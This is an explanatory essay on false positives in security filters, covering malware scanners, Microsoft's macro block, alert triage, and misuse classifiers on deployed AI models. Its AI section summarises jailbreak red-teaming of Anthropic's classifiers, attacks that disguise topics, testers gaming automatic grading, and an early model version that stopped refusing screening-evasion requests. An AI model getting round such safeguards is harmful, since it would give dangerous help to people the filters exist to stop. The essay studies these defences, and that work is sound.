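These benign hit rates are at least 160 times lower than the best one in the 2022 tests, but still about 50 and 90 times the administrators' limit. The workload is much closer to what the administrators would accept. At one minute per flag, reviewing either scanner's flags would take about half an hour a week, most of it spent on packages that are malicious.

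The precision in the table is based on reviewers' judgements of the flagged packages. Nobody reviewed all the unflagged packages, so these tests do not measure how much malware the scanners missed. Of *MalGuard*'s 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstration packages that users had uploaded as tests. The other six were pranks, including one that displays "Crazy Thursday".

Montaruli and colleagues also used their detector for a software company that wanted to monitor the 1,596 packages it used. Because the company had far fewer packages to check than the repository, they could set the threshold to a false-positive rate of 10%, 100 times the repository's, and the detector still raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

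To test adaptation, the researchers also altered malicious packages automatically without changing what the packages did, and 87% of the altered packages got past existing detectors. Training on such packages made their own detector 2.5 times as robust in the laboratory, but the gain was much smaller on 122,398 real packages uploaded over 80 days. There, the retrained detector found six more obfuscated packages than the original, a 10% increase, and two fewer of the others. Most real attackers were apparently not making the changes the researchers had prepared for.

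Those figures also imply that the original detector had found about 60 obfuscated packages in 80 days, so malware authors on PyPI were still using obfuscation several years after scanners began to look for it. They may have had little reason to stop, because PyPI had switched off its own checks and a package could spread until an outside researcher reported it.

### Microsoft's block on macros

Criminals used to email Office documents containing malicious macros, which are small programs, and persuade recipients to switch them on. A filter can look for suspicious features in a macro, but Microsoft decided to block macros in files from the internet by default, whatever they contain.

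According to Proofpoint, an email security company, Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block Excel 4.0 macros, an older type, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, the main type. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) reports that the first block took effect in January 2022 and that Microsoft planned to start the second in early April with users of a preview version. Until then, a user could enable a macro with one click. Users now see a warning with a link to an article about the risks, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

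In early July 2022, Microsoft withdrew the block on VBA macros, citing "feedback". Office Watch, a publication for Office users, complained that the company had done so without telling administrators first, and guessed that large customers had objected or that there was a serious bug. Microsoft began blocking the macros again on July 27, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022).

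Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) reports that the use of Office macros "collapsed" after Microsoft introduced the controls. According to Proofpoint, the block forced everyone from small-time criminals to the most experienced groups to change their methods. Attackers who had relied on predictable sequences of steps began trying many ways to deliver malware and changing them quickly. The changes have continued. TA584, a group that Proofpoint tracks, changed its methods several times in 2025, according to a notice on the page for SANS's *SEC595*, a security course.

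Proofpoint's own data come from billions of messages a day, but they cover only the mail the company handles, and it sells protection against the new methods. Other events could also have affected its counts. Pauses by the criminal group Emotet, for example, could have lowered them on their own. Emotet, which had returned after police took its network offline in January 2021, sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, over twice as many as any other group. Proofpoint (2023) says the group was active intermittently and slow to adapt to the loss of macros.

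The two announcements also gave attackers time to prepare, so the block could still have caused a decline before April 2022. The withdrawal in July offers a possible test. If attackers had returned to macros during those three weeks and stopped again afterwards, the block would be the most likely cause of the decline. But three weeks may be too short for a criminal group to change its methods twice, and many users had not yet received the block.

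Despite these problems, the evidence for adaptation is stronger here than for most of SpamAssassin's rules. The block had known dates, it affected a very widely used program, and the company that watched the attackers reported changes at every level of skill. Some spammers ignored a new filter rule, perhaps because they used pirated mailing software, but attackers who relied on macros had to respond to the block because it stopped their macros from running.

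### Blocking a route or flagging a feature

An attacker can respond to a rule that flags suspicious macros by writing a less suspicious one. That doesn't work against the macro block, which applies regardless of the macro's text. The attacker must find a different way to run code on the victim's computer, which probably takes more work than rewriting a macro and may fool fewer people. In the earlier model of high-volume senders, this would raise the one-off cost and lower the value of each message that gets through.

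Macro attacks fell, but that does not prove that attackers infected fewer computers. Proofpoint describes attackers who kept working and became less predictable, which may have made the remaining attacks harder to detect. Researchers would need counts of successful infections before and after the block to know how much it hurt attackers.

The block also disrupts legitimate work, which can be easy to overlook because the block is successful. It stops every macro in a file from the internet, so its benign hit rate on harmless macros in those files is 100%. Anyone who regularly received such files had to change how they worked, and the withdrawal of the block in July 2022 suggests that the disruption was considerable.

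Defenders who cannot block a method of attack have to get better at detecting it. Many organisations collect records of activity on their computers in one system and search them with expert-written rules. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) describes AMIDES, a system for detecting attackers who evade such rules. It learns from the existing rules and looks for activity that resembles what they were meant to catch. In tests with data from a German government agency, it identified 70% of evasion attempts without a false alarm, according to Fraunhofer's *AMIDES detects new varieties of cyberattacks*. Uetz and several colleagues work at Fraunhofer, a research organisation, so an independent test would be useful.

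A repository can also ban obfuscated code instead of only flagging it. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a gallery of browser extensions could require developers to submit code that is not obfuscated, and designed their detector to check this. A harmless but obfuscated extension would break this rule, but its developer could comply by submitting readable code. If obfuscation is as rare elsewhere as it is on npm, a ban that allowed minified code would affect few developers. Attackers would also have to submit readable code, but someone would still have to review it.

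## What operators report about filters on deployed AI models

Companies that run language models cannot block every question about chemistry or biology the way Microsoft could block every macro in files from the internet, because nearly everyone who asks about those subjects has an ordinary reason. Their filters have to separate a student's question from a weapon-maker's, and no single surface feature does that reliably.

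### Classifiers that read prompts and answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses language models it has fine-tuned to judge whether a text is harmful. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Unlike the encoded-blob rule, a trained classifier assesses the whole text, so it can allow an encoded image and stop a plainly worded request for a nerve agent.

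Filters still rely partly on rare features. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier that Anthropic trained to block attempts to set up a secret code with the model. Harmless prompts seldom do this, so the classifier has in effect learned a base-rate heuristic. The training also addresses the problem Glukhov and colleagues raised about such codes.

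OpenAI switched on its safeguards for models highly capable in biology and chemistry when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's filters as working in two stages. A fast classifier picks out text on a dangerous topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only that text.

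The topic is close to a required feature, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs an answer about biology. Like many required features, it is also common in harmless text, so the first stage only selects exchanges for a closer look.

An attacker can disguise the topic, but the disguise may make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that disguise an exchange, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%, where guessing would give about 25%. In the earlier model of high-volume senders, a message that gets through this way is worth less than the original. Because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, the researchers expected attackers to find others that reduce accuracy less.

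### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose that a cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes whatever it flags to an expensive one, and that the system blocks an exchange only if both flag it. Let *m*₁ and *b*₁ be the first classifier's hit rates on malicious and harmless exchanges, and *m*₂ and *b*₂ the second classifier's hit rates on the exchanges that the first has flagged. With a prevalence of *p*,

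odds that a blocked exchange is malicious = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *m*₁/*b*₁ × *m*₂/*b*₂.

The numbers in this example are invented. A service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are malicious. The first classifier flags 95% of the malicious exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. If the second classifier read every exchange, it would flag 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Malicious blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision |
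| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second classifier alone | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two stages, independent errors | 855 | 5,000 | 14.6% |
| Two stages, both flag the same harmless exchanges | 855 | 99,990 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the first classifier flags every harmless exchange that the second one would flag, so the first stage removes no false alarms and *b*₂ is 20% instead of 1%. The operator still saves money. If the second classifier costs 20 times as much to run as the first, the two-stage system costs about a tenth as much as running the second classifier on every exchange.

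The weakness of this design is that the second stage never checks malicious exchanges that the first stage misses. If attackers adapt until the first stage flags only 30% of their prompts, the whole system catches at most 30%, however accurate the second stage is. Operators can reduce this risk by lowering the first stage's threshold for flagging.

Shared misses do more damage when either of two layers can block an exchange on its own, as when a model can refuse a request that its filter has passed. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks. In the latter case, the second layer only adds false alarms. An attacker who keeps trying until something gets through is searching for these shared misses, so tests on old attacks tend to make layered systems look better than they are.

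### Anthropic's first public test

Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each item on the list. Software then creates more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak methods. After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

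To test the filters, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, and about 183 actively participated. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. The target was ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a best estimate of 4,720.

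Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail. When the researchers required the full detail an unguarded model gives, the best report had answers to five questions, and the best participant had answers to six across all their reports.

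One reported attack at first seemed to have succeeded completely because an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

According to the paper, the most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grading, for example with long answers that earned points simply because they contained so much. Their scores may overstate how much useful help they got. But participants paid for high grades also had less reason to look for the weaknesses in the filter that a real attacker would want to find.

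The researchers used the best participant's result to estimate the effect on someone who needs help with many steps in a row. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and leaves out partial answers and other sources of information. The estimate would not apply to an attacker with a universal jailbreak, because the same method would work at every step.

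The filter in this test refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that Sharma and colleagues called impractically high. They then built a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, the model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filter and 14% without it.

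The human test and the low refusal rate therefore come from two different systems. No participant in the bounty programme attacked the second version, and the automated test was static, although some of its prompts came from methods designed to get past classifiers. The refusal figure also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

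### How the refusal rate came down

Sharma and colleagues made three main changes to reduce false alarms: they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, added more varied training examples, and reset the thresholds. They chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, such as 5% of the single prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

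The longer list of permitted content gave the classifiers more harmless examples close to the forbidden subjects. Li and Liu got a similar benefit when they retrained their detector on harmless sentences that contained trigger words.

The second version also covered fewer subjects, which could have lowered the refusal rate by itself. The paper's results roughly separate the two effects. With the new methods and the original list of subjects, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, so the new methods account for nearly all of the fall from 44%. The shorter list of subjects probably explains much of the remaining difference.

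The improved filter refused less often than the original and still stopped more of the attacks that the researchers had collected. On a tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded when the model had only its own training to protect it. The original input classifier cut that to 2%, adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, and the improved filter cut it further. But the participants had designed those prompts against the original filter, so this was another static test of the improved one.

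### The 2026 successor

In further testing, attacks got past the 2025 design because each of its two classifiers saw only part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a smaller classifier as a first stage, which read everything and sent about 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier.

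In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and a probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already calculated the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

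The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not be enough to flag a harmless answer, a protection that a single-feature rule lacks. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then averages the scores from both stages.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious attacks found | Test queries |
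| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

An attack counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that got answers to all eight. Testers found four such methods against the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

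This is much better evidence than the 2025 test, because the system that people attacked also has a tolerable refusal rate. The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with roughly 24% for the 2025 design.

The improvement in security is less certain than it appears in the table, because the counts are small. If the final version were no more secure than the 2025 design, testers would still have found at most one serious attack about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight serious attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but this calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, when one skilled tester may send thousands. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between tests.

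Results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found a method that made the two-stage system, when run without the probe, answer every question in full. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the paper's main comparison implies. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they ran the 2025 design, it refused 0.073%. By that measure, the final version refuses about a third less than the old design and somewhat more than the two systems in between. The main comparison also mixes units, because the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. A conversation with five queries has five chances of a refusal.

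The researchers also tested whether two classifiers make the same mistakes. On about 7,000 old jailbreak exchanges, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, evidently because the two rely on different information. Combining two separate classifiers gave only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well.

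### Why a refusal rate does not give the precision

Both papers treat refusals on ordinary traffic as false positives. This is a good approximation only if misuse is much rarer than refusals, and neither reports how common misuse is.

The published refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries, doesn't show how accurate the filter is without knowing how many queries were malicious. If ten queries per million were malicious, the filter's precision could not exceed 2%, even if it caught all ten. If 100 were malicious, its precision could not exceed 20%. If 1,000 were malicious, every refusal might be correct, but the filter would miss at least half of the misuse.

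Developers of spam filters can sort a sample of mail by hand and expect to find plenty of spam. This is harder for operators of chat services, because a reviewer who read 10,000 random queries might find no serious misuse, and users might reasonably object to having their queries read.

An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry and biology and accounted for all refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate for those subjects. Sharma and colleagues report that their filter's false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The probe in the later system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

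The companies also decide what to measure and publish. Anthropic employees wrote the 2026 paper, and the 2025 paper omits some details of the method to protect the system. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from rebuilding the filter and repeating the tests. Some outsiders have attacked the system directly, and Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing versions of it.

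### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks several companies' AI safeguards to test them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined, though some systems took more work. On one leading system, an expert using an already public method got answers to forbidden biology questions in 10 minutes. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method.

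The report does not name the two systems, so the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours may not reflect one company's progress. Each figure also describes only one successful attack, so another expert might be much faster or slower. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

The improvement varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks little legitimate work. Computer security is harder, since a company testing its own network and a criminal attacking one may ask for much the same help.

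More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

An attacker has to spend the seven hours only once, just as a spammer has to fix a malformed date only once. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,400, no matter how many questions people then use it to answer. If 100 people split that, each pays $14. We therefore learn little about how much protection a filter gives from the time needed to find a jailbreak, unless we also know how long the jailbreak keeps working.

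### Repairing a filter after an attack

Developers can shorten that time by updating the filter as soon as they see a few examples of a new attack, an approach known as rapid response. SpamAssassin's developers built their update system for the same reason. Suppose people use the $1,400 jailbreak 100 times a day. Each use has cost $14 if the developer stops it after one day, but less than 50 cents if it works for 30 days.

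A constitution suits this approach because a developer can add a description of the new threat and have a language model write many training examples from it. Sharma and colleagues tried a large change of this kind when they retrained their filter for a different list of subjects. AISI says some systems have become harder to attack partly because universal jailbreaks are found and fixed faster.

A developer has to learn of an attack before responding to it, and the people who benefit from the attack have no reason to report it, though bounty programmes give testers a reason to do so. Quick retraining can also cause more false alarms, as it did with the pop-up detector that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested.

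Rapid response is impossible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer, and whoever runs it can remove the filter. Davies reports that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a repair to a different layer of protection, the model's own refusals. Before OpenAI released the model on November 17, 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions to test, including one with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused such requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

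Every version with the full set of safeguards refused these requests throughout the assessment. A test of the complete product would have missed the failure, because the classifiers blocked the requests that the model failed to refuse. Until the repair, anyone who got a request of this kind past the classifiers would probably have received an answer. SecureBio had access from October 26 and received updated versions on November 6, so the repair was quick. Perfect results on the same requests are still weaker evidence that the repair worked than perfect results on new ones would be.

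### Different filters for different users

Operators can also reduce false alarms through trusted access, which means applying weaker filters to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model that OpenAI tests on medicinal chemistry and genomics.

The invented two-stage filter above shows why exempting verified scientists is attractive. With independent errors, it blocked 855 malicious exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose verified scientists account for 1% of the malicious exchanges and 60% of the false alarms. Exempting them would reduce the blocked exchanges to about 846 malicious and 2,000 harmless ones, and raise precision from about 15% to 30%.

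Attackers can respond to this rule too, by stealing a scientist's account or passing the identity checks under false pretences. If a quarter of the malicious exchanges came from verified accounts, the filter would block only 641 of them. The exemption is therefore only as safe as the identity checks. An operator could limit the loss by exempting verified users from some filters but not from those covering the most dangerous subjects.

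### Filters that hold up a release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers it uses to filter misuse. Anthropic had found that these classifiers fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models need. It had also delayed full internal use of one of the new models while it continued testing. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

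The quoted passage includes neither hit rates nor the kinds of misuse the classifiers handled badly. It is still informative, because a company has little reason to invent a shortcoming that delays its own products. It also fits the earlier rule for when blocking is worthwhile. Each miss does more harm when a model can give more dangerous help, so a filter that was good enough for the last model may be inadequate for the next, even if its hit rates have not changed.

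*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. According to Johnson, Anthropic has already taken in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture on those terms. If their access extends to user traffic, they could estimate the filter's precision by reviewing a sample of refused queries, which nobody can do by attacking the filter from outside. Estimating how much misuse the filter lets through would be harder, because they would have to find rare cases among the queries it passed.

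## What errors cost: interviews, alert counts and incidents

When a filter flags an item without blocking it, somebody has to check the flag. Many organisations leave this to a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks, sorts real alarms from harmless ones and responds to attacks.

### What analysts call a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviews with 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. They were more divided on whether their tools often failed to detect attacks. Five thought so, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

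The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. That analyst's team still had to look at every alarm. Among survey respondents who gave figures, one found one real threat in every 100 alerts and another found 50 in 200.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "false alarm". Some analysts use it for alerts where nothing relevant to security has happened, and use "benign trigger" for alerts where the rule has found what it was written to find but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that still run them and have accepted the risk. One interviewee thought that benign triggers made up most alarms. This may explain why 18 members of such teams told other researchers in 2019 that false positives were not a serious problem. *Ruling the Unruly*, a 2025 paper on detection rules, still describes researchers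 as divided over whether missing rules or unspecific ones cause these centres more harm.

Base-rate heuristics produce benign triggers by design. If the encoded-blob rule fires on an image stored inside a script, it has worked as written. Separating these alarms from those where a rule has not worked as written helps a developer decide whether to rewrite the rule or make an exception for one organisation. It does not save the analyst any time, and both kinds of alarm count towards the benign hit rate.

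That rate can differ greatly between organisations. One interviewee had a customer that apparently sells furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers try to insert into websites, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst called the rule poor but said the centre could not turn it off. Another team investigated a surge of unusual traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

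The interviewees were not a random sample. Most worked in Britain and in the security industry, and managers had helped to recruit them.

Analysts make mistakes even with local knowledge. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 employees of one centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct reason. If an analyst is right 83% of the time about both real attacks and harmless events, a verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by only about five. In a queue where one alarm in 100 is real, fewer than 5% of the alarms the analyst passes on would be real, and about one in six real attacks would be dismissed.

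False positives can also lead to missed attacks. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Target's new $1.6 million detector raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the alarm met with scepticism, and say that most centres avoid automatic responses because so many alarms are false.

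### Four years of alerts at a research centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115,617,526 alerts from the network monitoring software at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. The alerts cover 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap in the autumn of 2020.

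Before the gap, the software raised about 135,000 alerts a day. Afterwards it raised about 25,000, and a new system handled 44.9% automatically, for example by blocking the address responsible. That left nearly 13,800 a day. If all nine team members had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert. Axelsson had expected the person on duty to stop caring at 100 false alarms a day.

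For the period after the gap, the researchers worked with the centre's analysts to find out why the alerts had fired.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Precision depends almost entirely on what counts as a correct alert. It is between 27% and 51% if failed attacks count, depending on what the unknown alerts were, but the known figure is 0.01% if only successful attacks count. A spam filter's developers would count every blocked spam message as a success, but a team of nine does not have time to deal with attacks that have already failed.

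One break-in in November 2021 caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts behind the 0.01% figure, because the attacker used the captured server to probe other machines. Two other attacks caused the remaining 13. Excluding the November break-in, about one alert in 1.1 million came from a successful attack.

Outside testers working for the centre set off about 38% of the benign triggers, and failures in the logging system caused another 36%. The address with the most days of apparent attacks, 573, belonged to a test scanner that a team member had set up and not documented. Although the rules for automatic blocking were deliberately conservative, about 39% of the alerts that led to a block were benign triggers. Blocking a hired tester does little harm, but a filter for customers' email would be intolerable if the same proportion of the messages it blocked were harmless.

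The centre also had reports on 11 successful attacks from the years the alerts covered. Four raised no relevant alert. Account owners discovered two of these four, and the centre learned of the other two from other people or tools. With so few cases, the true share of missed attacks could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The 11 also exclude any attacks that nobody has discovered.

One of the four missed attackers had used the centre's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The team wrote a rule to detect this, and it fired when somebody later mined bitcoin from an internal account. It was one relevant alert among 24,921 that day, and it led to the discovery.

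An alert is also useful only once somebody reads it. In the November 2021 break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., about two minutes after the attacker got in, but an analyst didn't cut the server off until 7:11. Attacks in the centre's records began more often outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. Investigating an attack afterwards took 53 days on average.

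The centre keeps its network unusually open so that researchers elsewhere can reach its computers. A company behind a strict firewall would probably see fewer failed attacks. The counts also leave out alerts from software on individual computers. They don't include harmless connections that raised no alert, so they give the precision of the rules but not the benign hit rate.

### A date rule that ran out

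Some spammers put a future date on their messages to keep them at the top of the inbox. SpamAssassin had a rule against dates "grossly in the future", which its developers had defined as any year from 2010 on. The rule was sensible while such dates were rare in legitimate mail, but from January 1, 2010, nearly all legitimate mail had them.

*Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010) reports that the rule added up to 3.6 points to a message. At that maximum, a legitimate message needed only 1.4 points from other rules to reach the default spam threshold. A filter that blocked messages based on this feature alone would have stopped almost all mail.

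The developers released a correction at about 19:00 UTC the same day, but each mail server had to fetch it. LinuxSecurity reports that the developers had known of the flaw since 2008 and had fixed it in their own code, but had not released the fix to users of version 3.2. O'Shea apologised for the "grief" but did not estimate how many messages were affected. In the comments on LWN's *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010), one reader wrote that the rule had affected two major German internet providers, and another recognised it as the cause of recent false positives at their own provider.

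The benign hit rate rose from almost nothing to almost 100% because harmless mail changed, without any attacker being involved. SpamAssassin's usual tests were unlikely to reveal the danger, since volunteers run new rules on mail they have already received, and hardly any of it would have carried a date in 2010. The malicious hit rate also rose to nearly 100%, so anyone who tested the rule only on spam would have thought it had become perfect.

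Axelsson had warned designers against rules that might fire on kinds of harmless activity that do not exist yet. In this case, the exact start date of the activity was known in advance. The emergency fix changed the first forbidden year to 2020, and an LWN reader pointed out that this only postponed the problem.

### An antivirus update that disabled Windows

At 13:00 UTC on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released update 5958 to its virus definitions. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the update mistook svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run background services, for a virus. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that McAfee's software then quarantined the file and the computer shut down. Krebs on Security (2010) describes machines that restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Within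 hours, a thread on McAfee's support forum had more than 27,000 views.

Many companies used a central tool to send McAfee's updates to all their computers. The tool appears to have spread the faulty update faster, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, but it could not undo the damage because the affected computers were no longer on the network. Staff presumably had to repair them one at a time. By the following evening, US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a government notice, advised users to make sure they had update 5959 or later.

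McAfee normally tested updates before release. According to 404 Tech Support, the company explained that an engineer had changed the test environment to match a defence customer's and nobody had changed it back, so the tests did not reveal the fault.

The faulty definition was a signature for one virus, not a base-rate heuristic, but the incident shows a problem with measuring any benign hit rate. If a test collection contains 100,000 harmless files and a rule wrongly flags one, the rate is 0.001%, low enough even for PyPI's administrators. But if that file is part of Windows, the rule could affect close to 100% of computers. To estimate how much harm a rule might do, a developer therefore has to consider how many computers have each file and what would stop working without it.

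### A macro rule that deleted shortcuts

Microsoft's security software includes optional rules against behaviour that is common in attacks. One stops Office macros from calling certain Windows functions. On January 13, 2023, a faulty update made this rule match Windows shortcuts (the small files behind Start menu and taskbar icons), and the software deleted them.

The incident began at 08:51 UTC and Microsoft released a corrected update at 18:03, a little over nine hours later, according to a copy of the incident notice posted by AppRiver (2023), which resells Microsoft's services. The update stopped further deletions but did not restore the deleted shortcuts. In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Woodgate (2023) offered administrators a script that could rebuild them for many of the affected programs. Microsoft was on the script's fifth version by January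 23. Some users had trouble with Microsoft's scripts and wrote their own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*.

Most of the programs themselves were unharmed, although some users got errors when they tried to start them. Woodgate did not say how many computers had lost shortcuts.

The rule deleted files only where administrators had set it to block. In "audit mode" it records what it would have blocked, so the same false positives did almost no harm. Microsoft suggested using this mode until the correction was in place. This protected the shortcuts, but the rule no longer stopped malicious macros.

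### A backdoor among test files

Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages rely on XZ Utils, a free compression library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In February 2024, a maintainer who had spent more than two years gaining trust within the project hid a backdoor in the library. The attacker could have used it to run commands on affected servers without logging in.

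Part of the backdoor was in the library's binary test files, which a person cannot read as text. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) notes that such files are very common in this kind of library, so a few more were unlikely to get a careful review.

A rule against binary files among a package's tests would have flagged XZ Utils, but also many other packages. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports such files in 23 of 66 important Debian packages, or about 35%. If one of the 66 had a backdoor and the rule caught it, 22 of the 23 flags would be false alarms. The benign hit rate would be about 34%, compared with 0.1% in the encoded-blob example.

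The backdoored version came out on February 24, and a developer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor 33 days later without the help of a filter. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that remote logins had been using a lot of computing power. Posting as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund described noticing this during speed tests, which needed an otherwise quiet computer. Failed logins were taking more computing power than they should, and Freund then remembered an odd error message from a few weeks before. Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

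By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) says that Freund caught it before it went out in regular updates. The timeline records no use of it against a real server. The known damage was mostly cleanup work. Debian went back to an older version of XZ and rebuilt the machines that compile its packages, and the XZ project did not publish clean releases until May 29.

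The attack was easier to detect once it had been discovered. In the paper on binary files, GPT-5 summarised how the compromised version differed from an earlier one and correctly classified the changes as malicious. A smaller model, working from its own summary, classified them as harmless. However, the researchers already knew about this famous attack, and a single case can't show how many harmless updates the same method would flag.

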